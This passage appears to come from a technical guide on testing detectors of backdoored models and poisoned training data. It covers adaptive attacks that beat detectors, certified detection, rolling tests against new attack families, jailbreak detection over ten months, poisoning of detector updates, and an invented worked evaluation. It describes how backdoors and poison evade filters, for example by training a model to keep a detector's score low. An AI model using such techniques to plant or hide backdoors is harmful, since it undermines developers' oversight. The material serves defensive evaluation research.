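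Builders should also have a chance to check the result. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the builders of all thirteen defences before publishing and offered to share code or examples. The builders of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. If a detector is already in use, testers can send working attacks to its builders privately and publish only the outcomes.

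**Reporting effort and failures.** Papers that break defences usually describe only the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this doesn't teach others how to find such attacks, so they also described their initial hypotheses and failed attempts. Recording the effort an attack took also helps defenders compare detectors, because a detector that one person beats in an afternoon is weaker than one that takes a team three months, even if both end up with the same TPR.

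In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive testing, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. The test by Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggests that AI agents can now do part of the work, since an agent can revise its strategy after a failure. They want safety tests that give more confidence when run with more computing power. But attackers can use agents too, so a budget based only on human working hours would probably underestimate what attackers can do.

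### Is full knowledge too pessimistic?

A builder may object that real attackers will rarely have a copy of the detector. A company can keep its data filter private, and someone who poisons web pages may not know which companies will train on them. A defender who looked only at how a filter performs against an attacker with perfect knowledge of it might reject one that would stop most poison in practice.

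The order of events can also favour the defender. An attacker has to plant poison before training. If the defender chooses or changes the filter after collecting the data, the attacker can't study it in advance. The defender loses this advantage with a run-time detector, because an attacker can observe how it responds and adjust the next input.

A detector's design seldom stays secret, because researchers publish their methods, employees change jobs, and attackers can learn about a detector by trial and error. Security engineers therefore follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) describes defences that fail against adaptive attacks as a form of "security by obscurity". Developers of commercial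 systems have adopted the same standard. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers attacks that hide instructions in material an AI model reads, treats non-adaptive tests as a useful baseline but also tests defences against attackers who know how they work.

Kerckhoffs' principle allows some secrets, such as encryption keys. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a defence that relies on one. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random noise that a detector generates anew for each input meets both conditions. A secret detection method fails the first, because inventing a new one could take months.

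Reporting results for all three levels of attacker knowledge lets defenders judge how much a filter depends on secrecy. If a filter catches 95% of poison from attackers who don't know about it and 10% from those who know everything about it, it would lose most of its protection if attackers learned how it works. A company might reasonably use such a filter as one layer among several, but it should not expect the 95% rate to last if it publishes the code.

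### Why a failed attack proves little

When an adaptive attack fails, the detector may be robust or the attack may have been poor. One of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It caught 95% of CIFAR-10 adversarial examples from attackers who didn't know about it. The first adaptive attack also failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner worked out why, and their second attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first, they would have reported that the detector could withstand informed attackers.

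Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail only because whoever applied them made a correctable error. Detector builders have little incentive to look for such errors, since they want the attack to fail.

A count of failed attacks also can't give a reliable confidence interval for the success rate of future attacks, the way a count of false alarms on clean models can for the false positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 randomly chosen clean models, its false positive rate on similar models is probably below 1%. But if 300 adaptive attacks fail, the next attacker could still have a high chance of success, because the 300 attacks are not a random sample of what future attackers will try and may all share the same mistake.

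Some checks make a failure more informative, and most of the following are adapted from a checklist by Carlini and colleagues:

- The backdoor works on the same kind of model when there is no detector.
- The same testers can beat a detector that is already known to be weak.
- A larger budget leads to more success. An attacker who may reduce the ASR to almost nothing should always evade detection.
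- Attackers with perfect knowledge do at least as well as those with less. If they do worse, something is probably wrong with their attack.

Passing these checks rules out some errors in the attack, but a better attack may still exist. Carlini and colleagues warn that completely ineffective defences could probably satisfy their whole list.

### Certified detection

A certificate is a proof that a detector will catch every attack that meets a stated condition, whatever the attacker knows, so evaluators don't have to search for attacks that meet it. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presented the first certified detector of backdoored models. The detector works on image classifiers and requires the model and a small set of clean images, but no training data.

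CBD computes a number called the local dominant probability in three steps:

1. Take one image from each of the model's K classes, choosing images that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make many copies of each image with random noise added, and record the share of copies that the model assigns to each class.
3. Average these shares over the K images and take the largest.

If a clean model has four classes and noise does not change its predictions, each class has an average share of 0.25. If a backdoor trigger makes the model predict class 4 and changes images only slightly, some noisy copies of ordinary images will be close enough to triggered images to be classified as class 4 too. If this happens to 40% of the copies from each of the other three classes, the average share for class 4 is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55. CBD compares this share with the results from shadow models, which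 are clean models that the defender has trained, and raises an alarm if it is higher than nearly all of them.

The certificate depends on two properties of the trigger. Its size Δ is the largest change it makes to any of the K images, computed as the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its robustness π is the share of noisy triggered copies that still get the attacker's answer, taken from the image where that share is lowest. When the trigger is small, the noisy copies of a triggered image overlap with those of the original. If the model gives the attacker's answer for most of the first group, it must also do so for part of the second. For noise with standard deviation σ, that part is at least

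Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(π) − Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The local dominant probability can't be lower than this. If s is the alarm threshold, CBD is therefore certain to detect the backdoor when

Δ < σ × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(π) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(s))

With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, the certificate covers triggers of size up to 1.64 if π = 0.95, but only up to 0.84 if π = 0.8. Changing a single pixel of a colour image from black to white has a size of √3, or about 1.73, so the certificate would not cover it in either case. The detector may still flag triggers above these limits, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

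A detector that flagged every model would catch every backdoor, so a certificate also needs a limit on the false positive rate. CBD's limit holds if clean models under inspection tend to score lower than the shadow models. Xiang and colleagues expect this because shadow models are trained on less data, and they observed it on all four of their datasets. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, the limit depends on which shadow models are drawn but averages about 6%. The researchers also tried ignoring the 20 highest shadow scores as outliers, which makes the detector more sensitive but raises the average limit to about 25%.

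The table gives results for this more sensitive version, with 20 backdoored models for each combination. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The figures in brackets are the shares of backdoors the certificate covered.

| Trigger | GTSRB | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
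| Blended image | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 25% |

CBD detected many more patches than its certificate guaranteed, because patches change an image a lot. The certificate did better on random triggers of size 0.75 or less. It covered 98% of these attacks on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 and 84% on SVHN, but only 40% on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

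The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker trained the model or created the trigger, so it applies to future attacks as well as known ones. But attackers who know the certificate can choose an attack it doesn't cover. These attacks include large triggers, such as a rotation of the image or a visible object, backdoors with several triggers or target classes, and subtle triggers that differ from image to image and fail under noise. WaNet uses subtle triggers of this kind, and CBD does not detect it. Xiang and colleagues reply that such attacks are fragile. Taking a majority vote over noisy copies of each input quickly reduced WaNet's ASR, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Because the certificate has these limits, it does not contradict proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, including the one in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language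 Models* (2024), which holds even when the defender can read all the weights.

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a certified detector of poisoned training examples. It briefly trains a model on the suspect data, adds noise to each example and flags those whose predicted probabilities change unusually little. Its guarantee requires a minimum trigger size, whereas CBD's requires a maximum. The proof assumes that noise lowers the model's confidence in the answer the attacker wants, and the guarantee does not cover attacks with several triggers or attackers who control training.

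RPP's false positive rate should be at most α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the chosen error rate and n is the number of clean examples used to set the threshold. With α = 0.05 and n = 100, the limit is about 6%. But the rates measured at this setting in the team's certification experiments ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%, a much wider range than chance would explain, so at least one of the proof's assumptions probably failed. A likely candidate is the assumption that the clean examples used to set the threshold resemble the examples under inspection, because the model has trained on the inspected examples but not necessarily on those used for the threshold.

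The team also designed two adaptive attacks on RPP. The table compares them with ordinary BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10 and gives false positive rates in brackets. The imbalance is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

| Imbalance | Ordinary attack | First adaptive attack | Second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% (3.2%) | 92.0% (12.4%) | 81.5% (13.1%) |
| 100 | 100% (9.2%) | 71.0% (22.8%) | 61.8% (16.9%) |

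The first adaptive attack had to poison 10% of the training data to keep its attack success rate above 90%, and many attackers could not poison that much. The second caused a larger drop in detection at both levels of imbalance. Lin, Yu and colleagues do not claim that RPP withstands every adaptive attack, and since they designed both attacks themselves, an independent team might well push its detection rate lower.

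## Testing a detector that is updated as new attacks appear

A defender who learns of a new attack can retrain the detector on examples of it. A detector that misses most new attacks may therefore still be useful if the defender learns of them quickly and the retraining works. Testing a frozen detector doesn't measure how quickly the defender learns of attacks or how well retraining works, so a tester should run two versions side by side, one frozen at the cutoff date and one that the builders keep updating.

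### The rolling test

1. Train the detector on the data and labels available at the end of month t, and set its threshold. A label is a verified judgement that an item is poisoned or clean.
2. Test the detector on everything that arrives in month t + 1, before anyone updates it.
3. Add only the labels that a defender would have had by the end of month t + 1.
4. Retrain the detector and repeat the test on the following month.

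New families of poisoning attack are rare, so each period may have to last six months or a year instead of one month.

Suppose a new attack family appears in March and produces 100 poisoned items a month. The detector catches 20 a month until the builders retrain it on labelled examples, and 90 a month afterwards.

| Month | Never updated | Labels at the end of each month | Labels two months later |
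|---|---|---|---|
| March | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| April | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| May | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| June | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| July | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| August | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Caught, out of 600 | 120 | 470 | 330 |

Both updated detectors end up equally good, but the delay lets another 140 poisoned items through. A test that looked only at August would miss this. The tester should record:

- **Decay without updates:** the frozen detector's score in each period, which AUT can summarise.
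- **Recovery:** how far the score on a new attack family rises after an update, and how long that takes.
- **Labels needed:** how many items people had to check, including any that the detector set aside as too uncertain to classify.
- **Attacks missed before the update:** 80 in the example if labels arrive at the end of each month, and 240 if they arrive two months later.
- **Attacks lost in the update:** those that the old version caught and the new one misses.

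*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) measures losses of this kind with the negative flip rate:

NFR = (items the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong) / (all items)

If an update catches 30 of 1,000 known attacks that the detector used to miss, but misses 20 that it used to catch, the TPR rises by one percentage point. The negative flip rate is 2%, because those 20 old attacks now work again.

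### Labels from the future

The third step is easy to get wrong, because a researcher working with old data usually has labels that nobody had at the time. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, measured the effect on 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years. They retrained a malware detector every week and tested it on the following week's programs. When trained on the antivirus labels available at the time, it caught 72% of malware at an FPR of 0.5%. When trained on labels collected months later, it appeared to catch 91%. Splitting the programs by date does not prevent this error, because the labels on older training programs can still be newer than the test programs. Miller and colleagues therefore require the training labels to predate the test programs too, a rule they call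 temporal label consistency.

Expert reviewers can make up much of the difference. With ten reviews a day, the detector caught 77% of malware, and with 80 a day it caught 89%. The reviews were simulated using antivirus results from at least eight months later, so these rates depend on experts being as accurate as those later results. When the simulated reviewers missed 10% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of clean programs, 80 reviews a day raised detection to only 82%.

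Shorter label delays don't always help. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which compares ways of responding to changing data, removing the delay improved results on one group of data streams but worsened them on another. A tester who doesn't know how late the labels will be should try several delays.

### What retraining did for malware classifiers

Pendlebury and colleagues retrained two of their Android classifiers every month, and Kan and colleagues repeated the experiment over four years. Besides labelling every new app, both teams tried uncertainty sampling, a form of active learning in which people label the apps whose classification is least certain. The table gives AUT for F1. The first two columns of scores are from the original experiment and the last two from the longer one.

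| Share of new apps labelled | Drebin, 24 months | MaMaDroid, 24 months | Drebin, 48 months | DeepDrebin, 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first few labels helped most. In the original experiment, labelling 1% of the apps took 709 labels over two years, or about 30 a month, and raised Drebin's AUT by 0.13. Increasing the share from 25% to 100% took another 54,000 labels and did not raise its AUT. People can also label some apps and let the classifier label others. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that this combination performed about as well as full retraining with up to 90% less labelling.

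These results are probably somewhat optimistic because both teams used VirusTotal labels that had already stabilized. A defender retraining a month after an app appeared might not have had stable labels.

The teams also let the classifiers reject apps with uncertain classifications and leave them for people to inspect. In the original experiment, this raised Drebin's AUT to 0.72 but left 10,283 apps in quarantine. MaMaDroid rejected 3,595 apps and its AUT fell to 0.28, so the apps it rejected as uncertain were evidently not the ones it misclassified.

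A defender who plans to update a detector can also choose the wrong one by testing the candidates without updates. Over the first two years of the longer experiment, DeepDrebin scored higher than Drebin when neither was updated (0.64 to 0.61), but Drebin scored higher with 1% of new apps labelled (0.72 to 0.66).

Both teams warn that retrained classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time. When 1% of apps were labelled, Drebin's AUT was 0.72 over the first two years but 0.63 over all four, which implies an average of about 0.54 in the last two. Labelling every app nearly removed the decline.

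Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, found a similar pattern in newer data. They updated ten Android classifiers every month for 30 months, using 50 to 400 labels a month. On their main dataset, F1 declined over time for every classifier, however many labels they used. But the decline was mild on a second dataset and absent on two others, so a maintenance schedule that works on one dataset may not work on another.

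### Ten months of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a language model's safety training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a rolling test of a detector that inspects prompts before the model answers them. The dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites.

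The team simulated the other 3,000. They took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, then drew ten for each day, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. Each time a template appeared, they paired it with a new harmful request.

The detector was a small language model trained on the first month of data. A version that was never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Two other versions were retrained every week, and each was tested on the next week's prompts. One received correct human labels for every prompt. The other used self-labelling: it classified each week's prompts and then trained on its own answers as if they were correct. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole test.

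| Detector | Missed at 1% FPR | Missed at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-labelling worked as well as labelling everything by hand. The advantage over the frozen detector is clear only at the lower false positive rate, because the frozen detector's scores have a margin of error of two percentage points.

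Piet and colleagues attribute the success of self-labelling to jailbreaks changing slowly enough from week to week for the detector to label nearly all of them correctly. When they started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-labelling detector could no longer reach an FPR of 0.1%. At an FPR of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the version with human labels. At 1%, it missed 2.5%, slightly more than a detector that had never been updated. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also did slightly worse than no retraining, even after a month of human labels.

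Entirely new attacks were a more serious problem. The team tested two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, that were not in the dataset. Among prompts that produced harmful replies, the self-labelling detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks. It would have labelled the rest as harmless and trained on them.

A second detector, active monitoring, did better on these attacks, catching 51% and 79%. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, active monitoring separates the jailbreak from the request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers those too. It needs no training on known jailbreaks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%. It is therefore less accurate on familiar attacks, but it could find new ones for people to label.

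Most of the jailbreaks in the dataset reuse the same 76 templates. The averages therefore mostly measure how well the detector recognises an old template with a new request. A separate score for each template's first week would better measure how well it detects new attacks. The team also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

Prompts are much easier to date and label than poisoned data. A chatbot's operator knows when each prompt arrived, and can test a suspected jailbreak by running it and reading the reply. Even with prompts, the team had to estimate when the templates from the voting website first appeared, and kept only about 900 of 2,674 forum prompts that an earlier dataset had labelled as jailbreaks. A poisoned document may be on the web for years before a developer collects it. It has no effect until a model trains on it, and even then an investigator may need the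 trigger to see what it does.

### Dating the training data

A defender who can't recognise poison may still be able to limit how much of the training period an attacker can influence. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* gives every training example a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. Wang and Feizi assume that attackers can add or remove any number of examples but can't backdate them. They describe an attack by two lengths of time:

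earliness = end of data collection − date of the first poisoned example + 1

duration = date of the last poisoned example − date of the first + 1

If data collection ends in month 24 and an attacker adds poison from month 20 through month 22, the earliness is five months and the duration is three.

The temporal aggregation defence trains a separate classifier each month on the latest n months of data. The k most recent classifiers then vote on each input. An attack with an earliness of τ months can affect only the last τ classifiers. An attack with a duration of τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 classifiers in a row, because each month's data goes into n of them.

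Suppose 24 classifiers vote, each trained on a different month of data, and an attack began six months before the data end. Of the 18 older classifiers, 15 vote for "politics" and three for "travel". Even if the attacker controls all six newer ones, "travel" can't get more than nine votes, so "politics" wins. The defender can do this calculation for each prediction without knowing which data are poisoned or how much.

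Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, to be sorted into 41 categories. They used the same kind of rolling test, predicting each month's headlines with classifiers trained only on earlier months. With 24 one-month classifiers, a sizeable share of the predictions were provably safe from attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months before the end of data collection, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. Even without poisoning, the ordinary classifier was right only about 54% of the time.

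The guarantee does not depend on how the attacker makes the poison, so it covers future attacks. But temporal aggregation is a training method and does not detect poison. It also offers no protection from an attacker who spreads poison over several years. Testers of training-data filters can still use the two measures. For example, they could insert the same poison one month, six months and two years before an update and check whether the filter catches it before the model trains on it.

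### Backdoors that nobody has triggered

A rolling test assumes that the defender eventually learns which items were poisoned. But ordinary use may never reveal a backdoor whose trigger is rare. If one input in a million contains the trigger and a defender checks 1,000 random inputs a month, the defender has about a 0.1% chance of finding a triggered input in any given month.

Active learning helps only if the detector is uncertain about the attack. CADE, one of the methods that Herzog and colleagues tested, scores apps by how far they lie from typical examples of each class, on the assumption that unusual apps are the most likely to be misclassified. On the main dataset, the errors were concentrated among the apps that CADE scored as typical. A defender who labelled only the apps with the highest scores would have missed many of the errors.

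Defenders can also save effort by retraining only when incoming data change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports 400 experiments on malware in which this was about as accurate as retraining at regular intervals and required fewer updates. One of the paper's methods monitors the ratio of unusual items to ordinary ones. A few hundred poisoned documents among millions would hardly change that ratio, so they would probably not trigger an update.

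The tester knows which items are poisoned and has to withhold those labels from the detector for about as long as a real defender would lack them. One way is to release the labels for a new attack family only after someone has used its trigger a set number of times. Another is to repeat the test with the labels released after a month, after a year, and never. If the labels are never released, an updated detector may do no better on the new family than the frozen one.

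### Poisoning the updates

Updating a detector gives attackers a new way to influence it. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes two possible aims. An attacker can imitate a change in the data to force a needless update, which wastes computing time and may lower accuracy. An attacker can also add misleading data during a real change so that the system adapts more slowly.

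*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on a malware classifier that works alongside a drift detector. The drift detector picks out the programs that differ most from the training data, reviewers label them, and the defender adds them to the next training set. In the experiments, the attacker used a clean-label attack, submitting harmless programs that contained a trigger. The reviewers correctly labelled these programs as harmless, but the updated classifier could still learn to treat the trigger as a sign of a safe program.

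Yang and colleagues found that adding more poison did not always help the attacker. To succeed, malware with the trigger had to pass the classifier and avoid selection by the drift detector. Extra poison sometimes made the updated drift detector treat programs with the trigger as more unusual, which lowered the attack's overall success. The experiments assumed that every program added in the update came from the attacker, so they do not show how easily an attacker could get poison selected.

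With self-labelling, no human checks the labels the detector assigns to its new training data. If an attack gets past the detector once, the next version trains on it as a clean example. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that existing methods for continually updating malware detectors do not address robustness to attackers.

Testers can measure this risk by running the rolling test twice with the same attacks and labelling budget, once with ordinary updates and once with an attacker who can submit a limited number of items to each update. After every update, they should also run the detector on a fixed set of known attacks kept out of the training data. If the negative flip rate on that set jumps, the builders can return to the previous version while they find out why.

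## A complete evaluation, worked from claim to report

This section uses an invented detector of backdoored image classifiers to show how the separate tests fit together. All the numbers are made up except those credited to a named paper.

### The procedure

1. Write down the claim. The builders say that their detector finds backdoored image classifiers, whatever the trigger, if the defender has the model's weights and ten clean images per class. They promise a TPR of at least 95% and an FPR of at most 1% for 18 months.
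2. Freeze the detector. On 31 March 2025, the builders give the tester a container with the code, settings, pretrained parts and threshold. The tester keeps the test models secret.
3. Set the scoring rules before anyone sees a result. A backdoored model counts only if its ASR is at least 50% and its accuracy on clean images is close to a clean model's. The tester scans every model five times to measure variation, but only the first scan counts towards the score.
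4. Run the known-attack holdout, with 200 backdoored models and 1,000 clean ones.
5. Test later attacks. In each of the six quarters from April 2025 to September 2026, the tester picks two newly published attack families and plants 25 working backdoors from each in recent networks. The tester also trains 400 clean models on those networks. In the last quarter, 50 more models get known attacks, to separate the effect of new attacks from that of new networks.
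6. Plant known attacks differently. The tester tries ten changes to the training settings, with 20 models each, then trains 50 new models with the change that hid the backdoor best.
7. Give outside attackers a copy of the detector, six weeks and a fixed computing budget.
8. Run an updated version alongside the frozen one. The builders retrain it every quarter on labels that arrive a quarter late, and reset its threshold on recent clean models.
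9. Report everything, including the time a scan takes on a clean model. Nearly all the models a defender scans will be clean, and Abad and colleagues found that some defences run more slowly when there is no backdoor to find.

### The results

The last column gives precision if one model in 1,000 has a backdoor.

| Test | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-attack holdout | 96% (192 of 200) | 1.0% (10 of 1,000) | 8.8% |
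| Later families, quarter 1 | 90% (45 of 50) | 1.0% (4 of 400) | 8.3% |
| Quarter 2 | 86% (43 of 50) | 1.25% (5 of 400) | 6.4% |
| Quarter 3 | 80% (40 of 50) | 1.5% (6 of 400) | 5.1% |
| Quarter 4 | 78% (39 of 50) | 2.0% (8 of 400) | 3.8% |
| Quarter 5 | 70% (35 of 50) | 2.25% (9 of 400) | 3.0% |
| Quarter 6 | 72% (36 of 50) | 2.5% (10 of 400) | 2.8% |
| All six quarters | AUT 0.79 | 2.5% (latest) | 3.1% |
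| Known attacks in quarter 6 networks | 92% (46 of 50) | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Known attacks, hardest training settings | 62% (31 of 50) | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Attackers with full knowledge | 35% (14 of 40) | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Updated version, all six quarters | AUT 0.87 | 1.25% (latest) | 6.5% |

The frozen detector's AUT works out as follows:

AUT = (0.88 + 0.83 + 0.79 + 0.74 + 0.71) / 5 = 0.79

The two main precision figures are

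holdout: 0.96 × 0.001 / (0.96 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 8.8%

later: 0.79 × 0.001 / (0.79 × 0.001 + 0.025 × 0.999) = 3.1%

A defender who trusted the holdout would expect to examine about ten clean models for every backdoored one, but by the end of the test the number is about 32. Most of that increase comes from the rise in false alarms, so resetting the threshold on recent clean models would help more than catching a few extra backdoors.

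Most of the drop in TPR seems to come from the new attacks rather than the new networks, because the detector still caught 92% of known attacks in the newest networks. The steady decline from quarter to quarter is less certain. Each quarter has 50 models but only two attack families, so the order in which the families appeared could have produced much of the trend. The detector caught at least 80% of the models in seven of the twelve families. In the worst family it caught 10 of 25, and when the tester trained 25 new models to check this result, it caught 12.

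The results varied only slightly between scans. In each of the five scans, the detector caught between 231 and 243 of the 300 later backdoored models, or 77% to 81%.

The builders' original promise fails on both rates. The results justify a narrower claim:

> In the 18 months after the detector was frozen, it caught 79% of backdoored image classifiers on average across twelve newly published attack families, while its false positive rate rose from 1% to 2.5%. At those rates, if one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, about 3% of the detector's alarms will be correct. It caught 35% of the classifiers backdoored by attackers who had a copy of it.

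### When computing time is short

Abad and colleagues used 170 days of computing for 2,798 successful runs, or about an hour and a half each, excluding runs that timed out. Including preparation, errors and repeats, the study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. At the same pace, the roughly 4,300 models in the invented test would take about 260 days, not counting those the attackers discarded.

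With only 30 days, a tester could afford about 490 models. The tests most likely to refute the claim should come first:

1. **300 recent clean models.** False alarms largely determine precision when backdoors are rare, and the tester can reuse these models for every other detector. If the FPR were still 1%, eight or more alarms among 300 would occur only about 1% of the time. At an FPR of 2.5%, seven or eight is the expected number.
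2. **120 models with later attacks.** Ten models from each of the twelve families are more informative than 60 from each of two, because the claim is about new kinds of attack.
3. **40 models from attackers who know the detector.** This test needs more skilled work than computing. It comes after the later families because a detector that already misses most of those doesn't need a specially designed attack to refute it.
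4. **30 models with known attacks planted differently.** The tester should start with extreme poison rates and training lengths. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that Unicorn's reported detection accuracy against BadNets was 95% at a poison rate of 5% but only 54% at 0.1%.

The tester can use the builders' results for the known-attack holdout, since they will have run it already, and can wait to test the updated version until the frozen one has shown some promise. If the detector raises 30 alarms on the 300 clean models, the tester can stop, because the promised FPR is wrong and the builders need to fix the threshold before further tests are worth running.

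### The same plan for a filter of training documents

The claim, the cutoff date and the later attack families work the same way for a filter. The main change is in the outcome, which is whether a model trained on the filtered data still has the backdoor. Four other models make the result interpretable:

| Training data for the comparison model | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| The poisoned corpus, unfiltered | Whether the attack works at all |
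| The poisoned corpus, with as many documents removed at random | Whether having less data is enough to weaken the attack |
| The poisoned corpus, with all the poison removed | The best result any filter could achieve |
| A corpus with no poison, after filtering | What the filter costs a developer whom nobody has attacked |

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports most of these comparisons for a filter of paired images and text. Across 19 attack settings, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. After training, the ASR was at most 1% in 13 of the 19. In one of the others, ToxicTextCLIP, the filter removed 91% of the poison, which would look like a success on its own, but the ASR rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all the poison in a separate run lowered the ASR to 1.55%.

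The comparison models also help avoid crediting a filter for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. TraceGuard removed all the poison in an attack called CorruptEncoder, but that attack succeeded only 0.02% of the time without any filter. Against BadCLIP++, the average attack success rate was 4.2% after filtering and more than 87% after removing the same number of examples at random, so the choice of examples mattered. On corpora with no poison, the filter discarded 5% to 10% of the data, and 20% when the data came from several sources.

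A tester should include poison rates as low as a real attacker might use, because TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tried. The tester should also vary both the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data. The number determined whether attacks succeeded in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the share did in Draganov and colleagues' experiments.

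The model must train on the whole filtered mixture, since poison that looks harmless alone can become effective when clean data are added. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. A model fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other prompts answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all were. In principle, a filter that removed much of the poison from a heavily poisoned dataset could therefore make the backdoor stronger.

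The ASR that matters is the one in the finished model, because further training can strengthen or weaken a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor seemed weak after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the ASR with the file-path trigger was 92.0% in the largest model. The final ASR also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A tester who used only the smallest model, or stopped after pretraining, would have greatly underestimated the danger. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, further training on clean data slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor.

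Filters also need a different threshold, because they remain useful with many more false alarms. In work on removing unwanted capabilities, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that even poor classifiers could make good filters when the threshold was set for very high recall and the model being trained on the filtered data was large.

Evaluators should score outside attackers by the final ASR too. When Li and colleagues varied the wording of one attack to evade TraceGuard, the filter's recall fell to 12.67% and the final ASR rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. A combined change to images and text cut recall on BadCLIP++ to 1%, but it also weakened the attack so much that the ASR without any filter fell from 87.40% to 8.07%.

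Repeating the training takes a lot of compute but is necessary. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports ten filtering runs that each removed 99% of the poison and left 54 poisoned recordings. The attack success rate still had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points across the runs, ten times that of ordinary accuracy.

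Testers can save computing time by sharing training runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments, including two backdoors, while pretraining a single language model. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data, and a separate check found almost no interaction between them. But that check did not involve a filter, and Li and colleagues found that TraceGuard did not fully stop attacks when one corpus contained several. A cautious tester would filter each attack in its own copy of the corpus, then combine the surviving poison for one training run.

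### Judging a published claim

Readers can ask six questions about any published detector. Most of the answers below concern Khilar's method, which searches a fine-tuned language model's weights for a token from the trigger, without running the model. In the main test, it found a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

1. **What did the builders freeze, and when?** Khilar fixed the whole method in writing, then applied it to triggers built afterwards without adjusting any threshold.
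2. **Which attack families came later?** Khilar's later triggers were further phrases planted by fine-tuning, so they were new triggers of a known type.
3. **Who ran the adaptive attack, and did the backdoor still work?** Khilar ran it and beat the method. Training the model to keep the method's own score low reduced recovery to zero, with an ASR of 100%. For attacks that sometimes fail, *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) sets a useful example by giving separate results for models with an ASR of at least 25% and at least 50%.
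4. **Which base rate did the builders assume?** If they give none, readers can supply their own. With one backdoored model in 1,000, the 39% upper limit on the FPR of Khilar's corrected score would mean a precision of about 0.3%.
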